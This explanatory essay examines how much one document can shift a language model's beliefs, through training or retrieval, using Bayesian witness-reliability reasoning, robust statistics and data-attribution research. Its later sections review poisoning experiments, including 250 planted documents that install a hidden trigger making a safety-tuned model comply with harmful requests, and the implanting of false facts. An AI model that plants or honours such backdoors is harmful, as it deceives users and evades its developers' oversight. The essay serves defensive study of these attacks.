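# Bounding how much any single document can change a learned model's beliefs

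## What it means for one document to change a model's beliefs

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers produce one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a very large collection of documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers and forum posts. Many chatbots also fetch documents while they answer. Nobody has checked most of this material, and anybody with a website can add to it.

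Can a developer guarantee that no single document, whatever it contains, will change what a model treats as true by more than a set amount? Statisticians have worked on a closely related question since the 1960s because they wanted estimates that a few extreme measurements could not ruin. Privacy researchers took it up to hide whether any one person's record is in a database. Security researchers train separate models on different parts of the data and have them vote. Researchers in data attribution try to trace an output back to the documents behind it. Comparing these four lines of work requires fixed definitions of "belief" and "change".

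### Two routes from a document to an answer

A document can change a model through training. In pretraining, the long first stage, a training program feeds the model batches of text and computes an error, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. It then computes the gradient, which records how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. A document therefore contributes to one such update, or a few if it is long, along with the rest of its batch. Every later update changes the same weights again. Fine-tuning then repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen collection, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

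Training on a document once has a small but measurable effect on a model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and swapped in 7,814 chosen documents. They compared the result with the official run, which had the same data in the same order everywhere else. A new document that the model processed once was more probable at the end of training by 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), which makes each of its tokens about 2 percent likelier. The effect was zero until the model reached the document, then jumped, then decayed. Documents inserted early showed a gain of 0.0843 at the next saved checkpoint and kept about a fifth of it to the end. Documents inserted late gained only 0.0217, because the training steps had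 become smaller by then, but kept 82 percent of it.

The model's predictions also changed on documents it never processed. Held-out papers from the preprint server arXiv gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that an arXiv paper gained from its own inclusion, apparently because so many similar papers had been added to the training data. For bounding a single document's effect, the experiment's main weakness is that it changed thousands of documents at once, so it gives an average effect rather than the result of a single swap.

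Teaching a model a fact takes much more than making a text that states it more likely. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights trained on invented facts, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the data correlated at 0.93 with the chance that an OLMo model recalled it. So one exposure usually does little, but these results don't establish a limit on how much it can do. There are also exceptions to the link between exposure and learning. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents about a fact did not always teach it, and removing them did not always keep a model from learning it.

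The other way a document can change a model's beliefs is through the model's input, which leaves the weights unchanged. In retrieval, a search program fetches documents at question time and adds them to the input, so the next-token probabilities depend on that text as well as on the question. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this change as a move from $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, to $p(y \mid x, c)$, the probability once text $c$ is also in the input. It reports that after long political texts, the stated positions of Grok 4 shifted by 27.2 percent and those of GPT-5 by 13.5 percent.

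A single sentence in a prompt can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across world capitals, which all but the smallest models have learned well, the models gave the memorized answer only 30 percent of the time on average.

Text in the prompt seems to have a strong effect on a model's answers, but the effect often doesn't survive counterarguments. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts either through a persuasive prompt or through fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact. Both methods changed how the model answered related questions. When a second model argued against the false fact, the prompted model often dropped it, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept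 it unless the claim was absurd. But this compares one prompt with tens of thousands of documents, so it provides little evidence about how much a single training document can change a model's beliefs.

### Belief as a probability over a set of questions

"Belief" here is a measurement and carries no view about inner life. Fix a claim, such as "the bridge opened in 1850", and a set $Q$ of questions whose answers depend on it. Train a model on data $D$, ask every question in $Q$, and take the average probability that the answer agrees with the claim. Since training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), average over that as well:

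$$b(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \Pr(\text{answer agrees with the claim} \mid q, D, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the randomness in one training run. For a system with retrieval, $D$ includes the documents it can fetch. The value depends on $Q$, so anyone who promises a limit on belief change has to state which questions it covers.

Asking a model a question once is not enough to establish what it believes, and one reason is that its answer can depend on the wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrases of the same questions to 13 models, with random sampling switched off. Overall accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points, but up to 47 percent of the paraphrase sets drew conflicting answers, and on up to 23 percent of questions the verdict for the original wording differed from the majority verdict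 over all wordings. The effect was larger in Fouilhé and colleagues' conflict tests, where the form of the question alone could change how often a model gave its memorized answer by as much as 95 percentage points.

Sampling adds more noise. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the models' stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 under the same prompt. If an experimenter asks once before inserting a document and once after, a ten-point difference is almost no evidence that the document changed the model's belief.

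Training runs also differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared copies of small models (up to 410 million weights) that differed only in their random seed. The copies ended up close together on common words, but further apart on rare tokens than they were before training. Names and dates from obscure pages are often rare tokens, so this noise is probably worst where single documents matter most. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports benchmark scores that varied greatly among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights differed. The likelihood of whole documents varies less. Banaei and colleagues found a spread between seeds of only 0.0075 nats per token, about a third of the effect of one exposure. The usual remedy is to average over runs, five or more according to *Efficient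 and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026).

The probability of the sentence that states a fact can stay raised after the model can no longer answer questions about the fact, so tracking that probability doesn't replace asking the questions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that wrote facts into a model one after another until some earlier ones became unusable, meaning that the model answered no held-out question about them correctly. When such a fact had been taught by repeating a statement, the statement still kept about 69 percent of its gain in log-probability.

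Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether an average over questions measures anything coherent. They used 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for kidney disease. From some of the answers they inferred a degree of belief for each case, which they used to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, for which an average may only summarize unrelated tendencies.

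### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The leave-one-out effect of a document $d$ in the data $D$ is $b(D) - b(D \setminus \{d\})$, the model's belief with $d$ included minus its belief when the training or answering is repeated without $d$. Feldman (2019) used the same comparison in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to define memorization as the chance that a model labels a training example correctly minus that chance when the example is left out of training.

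One-document sensitivity is the largest value of $|b(D') - b(D)|$ over all data sets $D'$ that differ from $D$ by one document. The differing document can be any document, including one that nobody has written yet.

We can also measure how many documents it takes to change a belief by a given amount $\eta$. This is the smallest $m$ for which some set of $m$ changes moves the belief by at least $\eta$. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) divides this count by the size of the data to define the threshold breakdown point. It also defines the $m$-sensitivity, the largest shift that $m$ changes can force. One-document sensitivity is the case $m = 1$, except that the paper considers only replacements.

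An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Nine pages give 1850 as the year a bridge opened, and a tenth gives 1851. One simple learner sets its belief in 1850 to the share of pages that give 1850. Another uses 1850's share of all mentions of the opening year. Each page mentions its year only once, so both learners arrive at 0.9.

| | Learner that counts pages | Learner that counts mentions |
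|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of a page giving 1850 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| One-document sensitivity | 0.1 | nearly 0.9 |
| Documents needed to move the belief by 0.4 | 4 | 1 |

Each of the ten pages has the same leave-one-out effect on both learners. But replacing one honest page with a page that repeats "1851" a thousand times drops the mention-counting learner's belief in 1850 below 1 percent. Removing existing pages could not have revealed this weakness, because none of them did that. A guarantee has to cover documents that an adversary has yet to choose, and only one-document sensitivity and the number of documents needed cover those.

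Leave-one-out effects are also hard to measure. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of these effects for 50 training examples in a toy collection of 1,024 text sequences, which took 2,550 training runs because it used 50 random seeds to average out the noise. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the noise of retraining often hides the effect of a single example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found, for a small network, that the effect shows up in the average over very many runs.

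Sensitivity and the number of documents needed to move a belief constrain each other. If no single change can move the belief by more than $s$, whatever the rest of the data looks like, then moving it by $\eta$ takes at least $\eta / s$ changes. For the learner that counts pages, the minimum is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 replacements in a set of ten, as in the table. This bound may fail if the limit $s$ holds only for the current data, because one planted page might make the learner more sensitive to the next.

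Experiments with planted documents can only give an upper bound on the number of documents needed for a given change. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, so no more than 250 were necessary for that change. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that a given answer stays the same, or avoids a given output, after up to $k$ changes to the data.

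### Adding, removing and replacing

Adding a document makes the collection one larger, removing one makes it one smaller, and replacing one leaves the size unchanged. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so it changes a belief by at most the sum of the changes from those two steps. If no single addition or removal can change a belief by more than 0.05, no replacement can change it by more than 0.1.

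Someone who publishes a new page adds a document, someone who edits an existing encyclopedia article replaces one, and a publisher who withdraws an article removes one. Experimenters also have to choose among these changes. Banaei and colleagues replaced text so that both runs processed the same number of tokens, whereas *LoRIF* deleted an example and left its batch one example short. All of this assumes agreement on what one document is, which copies and split pages complicate.

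### Why people want a bound, and why they might not

The most obvious reason to limit a single document's influence is poisoning, which means planting or altering documents to change what a model says. Souly and colleagues point out that pretraining text comes from the public web, where adversaries can edit it, and that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, gave a harmless demonstration by inventing an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that her team put out two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024, one of which admitted that the whole paper was made up. By April, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real. The short gap suggests live search more than training, but the answers alone don't show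 which was responsible.

A single document can also give a model a false belief without anyone intending harm. The only source on a subject may contain a misprinted dose or a badly scanned date, and some scientists cited the bixonimania preprints in earnest.

Privacy is a different reason to limit one document's influence. Training data can include medical records and private messages, and a model strongly influenced by one document may reveal its contents, or at least its presence in the training data. In the OLMo experiment, the risk of revealing a document's presence looks modest after a single exposure. Even with the official run for comparison, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. For arXiv papers that the model processed eight times, the figure was 79 percent.

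Limiting how much one document can change a model's beliefs makes rare facts harder to learn. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that other people's may appear only once, for example in an obituary. A model cannot learn such a birthday if no single document can affect its beliefs. Feldman made the general argument in the setting of classification. When a learner sees only one example of a kind, it cannot tell whether similar cases will appear again or the example is an outlier. To learn the useful examples, it has to memorize the useless ones too. It even has to memorize some wrong labels, as long as the label it sees is more likely to be right than any other.

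### Two mills

A small example shows the conflict. An accurate page gives the year a village mill opened, which could be any of the 200 years from 1700 to 1899. A planted page gives a false year for a mill in another village. Each is the only page on its question. The two pages read alike, and the learner sees only their text.

If the learner initially considers all 200 years equally likely, it gives each a probability of 1/200, or 0.5 percent. It responds to the honest page and the planted page in the same way, so if its belief in the first mill's true year rises to 90 percent, so does its belief in the second mill's false year. A rule that stops any one document from moving a belief by more than 10 percentage points would hold both beliefs to at most 10.5 percent, which protects the learner from the lie but also leaves it knowing little about the first mill. Measuring influence afterwards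 doesn't distinguish the pages either, because removing either page returns the corresponding belief to 0.5 percent, making their leave-one-out effects equal. The learner could determine which page to trust only by using information from outside the text, such as a record of who published each page.

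## How much one document should change a belief

If a reader knows who published a page about a mill and how often that publisher is wrong, Bayes' rule gives how much the page should change the reader's belief in a claim it contains. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The reader gets the new odds by multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the page would contain the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the page would contain it if it were false. A cap on the page's influence is too tight if it prevents a change this large, and too loose if it allows a larger one.

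### The weight of a single page

Call a page unreliable if its content has no connection to the truth, whether because its author guessed, misread a record or lied. Let $r$ be the probability that a page is unreliable, and $q$ the probability that an unreliable page makes exactly the claim in question. If the claim is true, a reliable page makes it for certain and an unreliable page makes it with probability $q$, which gives $1 - r + rq$ in total. If the claim is false, only an unreliable page can make it, and the total is $rq$. The likelihood ratio is therefore

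$$\frac{1 - r + rq}{rq}.$$

In the mill example, the reader starts with a probability of 1/200 for each possible year, or odds of 1 to 199. Suppose 5 percent of the publisher's pages are unreliable. If those pages give a year at random, $q$ is 1/200, the ratio is 3,801, and the reader's belief in the stated year rises to about 95 percent. But if the village wants to hold a bicentenary festival and every unreliable page gives the one year that suits the festival, $q$ is 1 for that year, the ratio is only 20, and the belief rises to about 9 percent.

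| Share of pages that are unreliable | Year that unreliable pages give | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Random | 3,801 | 95% |
| 5% | Always this one | 20 | 9% |
| 50% | Random | 201 | 50% |
| 50% | Always this one | 2 | 1% |

A careless publisher with no stake in the answer can therefore deserve more belief than a much more careful one whose errors all favor the same year.

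Two centuries ago, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how a witness's motive affects the credibility of a report. In his example, a witness who lies one time in ten reports that ticket 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 tickets. If the witness has no reason to prefer any number, the report is 90 percent likely to be true. If the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability falls to 7.5 percent. Laplace then replaced the tickets with 999 black balls and one white ball. When the same witness reports a white ball, the report is less than 1 percent likely to be true, although drawing the white ball was as improbable beforehand as drawing ticket 79. The difference is that someone lying about a ticket has 999 false numbers to choose from, whereas someone lying about a black ball can only say "white". So improbability alone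 is not a reason to doubt a claim. A precise date can be quite safe to accept from one page, while a yes-or-no claim about something rare, such as lightning striking the mill on its opening day, usually isn't.

The reader can discount the festival's year only if they know about the festival. If a liar's preferred year looks arbitrary, the reader has to estimate $q$ at 1/200, and their belief in the false year reaches 95 percent. Bayes' rule makes the reader right about this publisher's pages 95 percent of the time on average, but that average doesn't help much if an adversary wrote the page they are reading. If adversaries can easily imitate the publisher, $r$ is no longer 5 percent, and a reader who still uses the old figure will believe the pages too strongly.

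### When a second page counts

Suppose a second page also gives the festival's year. If the two pages are independent, meaning that one being unreliable doesn't make the other more likely to be, the second contributes another factor of 20. The combined ratio is then 400, and the belief rises to about 67 percent. If the second page is a copy of the first, it would give the same year whether or not that year was correct, so its ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 9 percent.

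The reader often won't know which of these cases applies. If the second page is a copy with probability $c$, its ratio when $q = 1$ is $1/(c + (1-c)r)$. A 10 percent chance of copying cuts the ratio from 20 to about 7, and the final belief from 67 to 41 percent. Two pages by the same author under different names are no better than copies here, even if they share no wording.

Laplace made the same assumption explicit. One witness tells the truth nine times in ten and another seven times in ten. If both report the same number drawn from an urn of 100, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 2,080, provided that they have no "secret agreement". If they would always settle on the same false number when both lie, the chance rises to 1 in 22. In *De la probabilité des témoignages*, Laplace also noted that agreement is worth much less if the two could hear one another. Retelling can even lose information.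 If a guidebook copies a year from a parish record, a local history copies it from the guidebook and a website copies it from the local history, and each step has a 5 percent chance of substituting a random year, the website is right only about 86 percent of the time.

When a second page agrees with the first, the reader should also trust the first page more. When unreliable pages always give the festival's year, seeing that year on a page raises the probability that the page is unreliable from 5 to 91 percent. An independent page that agrees lowers that probability to 37 percent. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a Bayesian model of this kind. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for it when they tested how people revise their trust in independent sources and in sources that share a background.

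### Bayesian models with a built-in limit

So far the reader has needed to know $r$ and $q$. Statisticians have also built models that automatically discount an observation when it conflicts with the others. Suppose nine records put a mill's height at 20 meters and a tenth puts it at 200. A model with normally distributed errors and no initial preference among heights would estimate the mean, 38 meters, which is far from all ten records. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (2012), O'Hagan and Pericchi call such compromises unrealistic for this reason. The normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, gives them much more probability, so the model can treat the tenth record as a large error and keep its estimate near 20.

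The slope of a record's log-likelihood measures how hard the record pulls on the estimate. For a record $x$, a candidate height $\theta$ and errors on a scale of one meter, the slopes are

$$\text{normal: } x - \theta \qquad\qquad \text{Cauchy: } \frac{2(x-\theta)}{1+(x-\theta)^2}.$$

Under the normal distribution, a record's pull grows without limit as its distance increases. Under the Cauchy distribution, the pull peaks at 1 when the record is one meter away, then shrinks to about 0.01 at 180 meters. The record of 200 meters therefore moves the most probable height by less than a millimeter, while a record of 22 meters would move it by 4.5 centimeters. The Cauchy distribution works well against misprints but is weaker against an adversary, who can choose the false value with the strongest pull.

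*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and the formal theory to papers by Philip Dawid in 1973, Bruce Hill in 1974 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. The theory also covers conflict between an observation and the prior, the model's belief before it sees the data. Whoever builds the model decides in advance which should give way by choosing the distributions of the errors and the prior. If the errors have heavy tails and the prior is normal, an observation eventually loses its influence as it becomes more extreme. If the errors are normal and the prior has heavy tails, the prior loses its influence instead.

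Only one page gives the mill's opening year, so there is no conflicting source that would make a heavy-tailed model discount that page, honest or planted. These theorems are also far from covering language models. O'Hagan and Pericchi wrote that the results did not begin to address models of the complexity in routine practical use, and the more recent *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) is about linear regression.

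A related approach changes the updating rule itself. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, study beliefs of the form

$$\pi(\theta \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) \propto \pi(\theta)\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(X_i, \theta)\right),$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $\rho$ is a loss, a penalty for how badly $\theta$ fits an observation. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The paper proves that if the slope of the loss has a limit, then under mild conditions on the prior the posterior has bounded influence: adding a tiny fraction of contamination, however extreme, changes the belief only by a limited multiple of that fraction. With normal errors a single observation can move the posterior as far as an adversary likes. With a convex loss of limited slope and an uninformative prior, that takes half of the data.

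Other versions build the loss from a robust divergence, a measure of the mismatch between model and data that gives little weight to observations that are improbable under the model. *Robust Bayesian Regression with Synthetic Posterior* (2019) uses one such divergence, under which an observation's influence falls quickly to zero as the observation becomes more extreme. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) proves that influence is bounded for a method that infers the contamination along with the model.

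Bounded influence in this sense covers only very small amounts of contamination, but one document is a large share of the evidence when only one or two address a question. A stronger condition limits the effect of a whole document. If the loss on any document differs by at most $B$ between any two answers, adding one document multiplies the odds between those answers by at most $e^B$. For example, setting $B$ to 2.94 caps this multiplier, the likelihood ratio, at about 19.

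### Can one cap fit every page?

A page whose publisher makes only random errors should move the reader's belief by 94.5 percentage points, so a rule that limits every document to 10 points is much too tight for that page. The limit fits a page that gives the festival's year fairly well, since that page should move the belief by 8.6 points, but it is too loose for a copy, which should not move the belief at all. Changing the limit doesn't solve this, because a limit loose enough for the first page would also let a motivated lie raise the belief to 95 percent.

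A cap only sets a maximum, though, so a system that already gave each document its proper weight could have a high cap and rarely reach it. The case against a low, uniform cap therefore depends on whether the system can judge sources, their motives and their independence.

Language models respond to sources but are bad at recognizing repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations, and measured how adding source names shifted the answers. Most models favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when the table from a social media account appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's table, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts each had a table, but only 6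 when both accounts were named above a single table. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, counting the second account as new evidence however the tables are arranged and giving no extra weight to a repeated table.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent. The tests used multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, on models with at most 72 billion parameters. Newer systems may do better, but they would still have to handle pages that name a false source.

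Some evidence suggests that training discounts scattered errors more than coordinated ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59 percent, measured against every error that could have occurred. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49 percent. The contrast persisted in models with up to 3 billion weights, although models did favor the correct solution over one false rule of a different design. The effect resembles the difference between a small $q$ and a $q$ of 1, but it is far too weak to protect against a coordinated lie.

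There is a good argument for a uniform cap when a system can't tell these cases apart. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber asked how to choose between two hypotheses when a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data could be anything. As Saha and Ramdas explain in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024), he computed each observation's likelihood ratio and replaced any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. Huber proved that this gives the best worst-case tradeoff between the two kinds of error.

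If every uncorrupted page gives the mill's true year, the upper limit from Huber's equations is $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$, which is 19 when $\epsilon$ is 0.05. That is almost the ratio of 20 for the festival's year, so the cautious policy is to treat every page as though somebody wanted its claim believed. A single honest page then raises the belief to only 9 percent, but three independent ones raise it to 97 percent, so the policy barely reduces belief in well-documented facts. The cap has to apply to independent sources rather than to pages, because otherwise three copies of one page would raise the belief just as much.

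Someone also has to choose $\epsilon$, and the limit depends heavily on that choice. At 1 percent corruption the limit is 99 and one page can raise the belief to 33 percent, while at 20 percent the limit is 4 and one page can raise it only to 2 percent. According to *A General Decision Theory for Huber's $\epsilon$-Contamination Model* (2015), nobody can estimate $\epsilon$ from the data when the corruption may take any form. A developer with reliable publication records could audit publishers separately and set a higher limit for those with fewer corrupted pages, so that a page from a trusted archive could change the model's beliefs more than an anonymous page could.

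## How few documents change a trained model

Ordinary training includes no step that assesses a document's reliability or limits its influence, so only experiments can show how much a few documents change a model. In most of these experiments, researchers plant documents in the training data and count how many it takes to produce a given change. The counts range from about a hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the stage of training and on whether the rest of the data contradicts the planted documents.

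### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the runs used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The others, at the two smallest sizes, used half or double that many. The team scattered through the ordinary text 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

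The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger phrase meant visibly damaged text, and every model trained on 250 or 500 planted documents showed a rise of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was not visibly better protected, so success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

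Fine-tuning gave the same result. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples that taught it to comply when the trigger phrase was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted ones the attack needed. The model still refused when the phrase was absent or slightly different, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change.

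The arrangement of the planted documents also matters. When the team resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, the model needed more planted documents in total if each batch contained more of them. They suspect that the effect depends on the number of successive updates that include planted text. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a case in which clean data helped the attack. Fine-tuning on 5,000 planted examples alone produced none of the intended answers in German, even with as many updates as the largest mixture took, but mixing in clean examples made such answers appear. With only 500 planted examples, adding clean data lowered the rate of these answers again once batches contained fewer than one planted example on average. A fixed count is therefore a good summary over a wide range of conditions, but it doesn't hold in all of them.

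The effect can also fade with further training on clean text. Souly and colleagues trained a half-trained model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and this behavior slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further updates on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on the mixture of planted and clean batches, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about why. They also did not test whether a trigger from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

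A trigger phrase is probably easier to install than a false belief, because the phrase appears almost nowhere else in the data and the planted documents have nothing to compete with. A false claim about the capital of France competes with every document that gets the capital right. A false claim about when the village mill opened is closer to the trigger phrase, because no other page gives the year. If well-known facts turn out to need thousands of planted documents, that is little evidence of how safe the obscure ones are.

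Planted text must reach the training data to affect a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public discussion pages are a feasible route, and offers a method for estimating whether such text survives web crawling and filtering. Because some documents may be lost along the way, someone who needs 250 in the training set may have to publish considerably more.

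### Teaching a new fact

A model needs many exposures to learn a new fact, even when it has no earlier answer to replace. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* found that this took 300 to 1,000 exposures for invented facts, where the experimenters knew exactly how often each one appeared. Studies of natural text report much slower learning, but the paper suggests that they may overcount exposures, because a page can mention a person without stating the fact in question.

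In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model of the OLMo 2 1B design on 210 billion tokens. To teach it the contents of four invented texts, they paraphrased each text 10,000 times and used a program to adjust how many paraphrases the model saw. Every 1,000 updates, the program measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers to questions about the texts, then added more or fewer paraphrases to keep that probability on a rising target. By the end, the program had added 26 million tokens, or 0.012 percent of the data, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly.

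That comes to about 6.5 million tokens per text to get one answer in four right, which seems like a lot, but the program was also maintaining the knowledge throughout training. A single burst near the end might have needed fewer tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that the small model they used for the paraphrases may have written less informative text than people would.

The same training run included much smaller doses. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions from standard tests with their correct answers, then compared the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on others. Four repetitions raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19 points. Even the one-point gain is doubtful because, among questions inserted only early in training, four repetitions seemed to have a lasting effect while some larger doses did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk attributed this to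 differences between the sets of questions. Much of the gain from early insertions disappeared by the end of training, although 144 repetitions still had a measurable effect.

Averages like these hide a lot of variation between facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with a billion weights through training and found that it learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times in its data and forgot 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of the rare facts may have been easy to guess, but a model doesn't always need hundreds of exposures to learn a fact.

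The form of the exposures also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, models trained on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications of a fact could apply it to new questions far better than models trained on one repeated sentence. A single long document can contain dozens of restatements and implications. If this variety also helps when it is all in one document, an adversary could fit many useful exposures into that document, and the number of documents would be a poor guide to how much the model was taught.

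### Replacing an old belief

Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to change something a model already believed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, all supporting one false claim. The model typically began to agree with the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Additional documents helped with absurd claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before fine-tuning explained roughly 60 percent of the variation in success between claims.

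Training on 2,000 documents repeatedly, for as many updates as the full set of 40,000, worked about as well for plausible claims, but agreement with one absurd claim fell from 80 to 50 percent. So part of the apparent need for thousands of documents is a need for thousands of exposures, which a few widely copied pages could supply.

The models also held the plausible false beliefs fairly deeply. In one test, a model trained to believe that bakers use 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. On tasks like this, the fine-tuned models mostly acted on the false claim. Telling them that they had just learned something false reduced their agreement only slightly, and making another model reason for longer had almost no effect. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity could still separate most of the implanted claims from true ones, but not the most plausible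 ones.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models learned the claim equally well in each case. By contrast, in tests by Schuster and colleagues, most models favored a government agency over a social media account when both appeared in the prompt. A developer therefore can't count on a model to discount a dubious publisher as a Bayesian reader would, at least in this kind of fine-tuning.

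In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested shorter texts, single sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 such statements per country, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion weights preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. After 500 statements, two of the smaller models still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases each. But in the smallest model, the true capital's lead over the false one in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token, so counting only wrong answers would have missed nearly all of the change.

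The result also depended heavily on which questions Tian and Rizoiu asked. They asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from seven of the answers. For the models that almost always preferred the false capital in direct comparisons, the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements. The rule can correct one wrong answer, but the effect was already smaller in the individual answers, before the rule combined them.

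Further training doesn't reliably undo the damage. In one set of runs, 2,048 more updates on text that never mentioned the countries increased the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals fixed the direct comparisons almost completely. But when the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models picked the right city in 10.8 percent of games, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on falsehoods reached 88.4 percent after the same correction. The corrected models' yes-or-no answers had become close to random, and they didn't usually pick the false capital either. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the models kept most of their ability to pick the right city.

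The smallest experiment on a real piece of misinformation used 100 passages. In January 2020, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on a small set of 256,000 tokens, and 100 passages from the false account made up 1.76 percent of it. After this training, 15 of the models' 36 answers about the fires included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only seven of those 15 answers included the figure 183.

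The three false-exposure runs gave 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In separate questions about how many people were charged, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 with more training, but the models still tended to report a number far too high.

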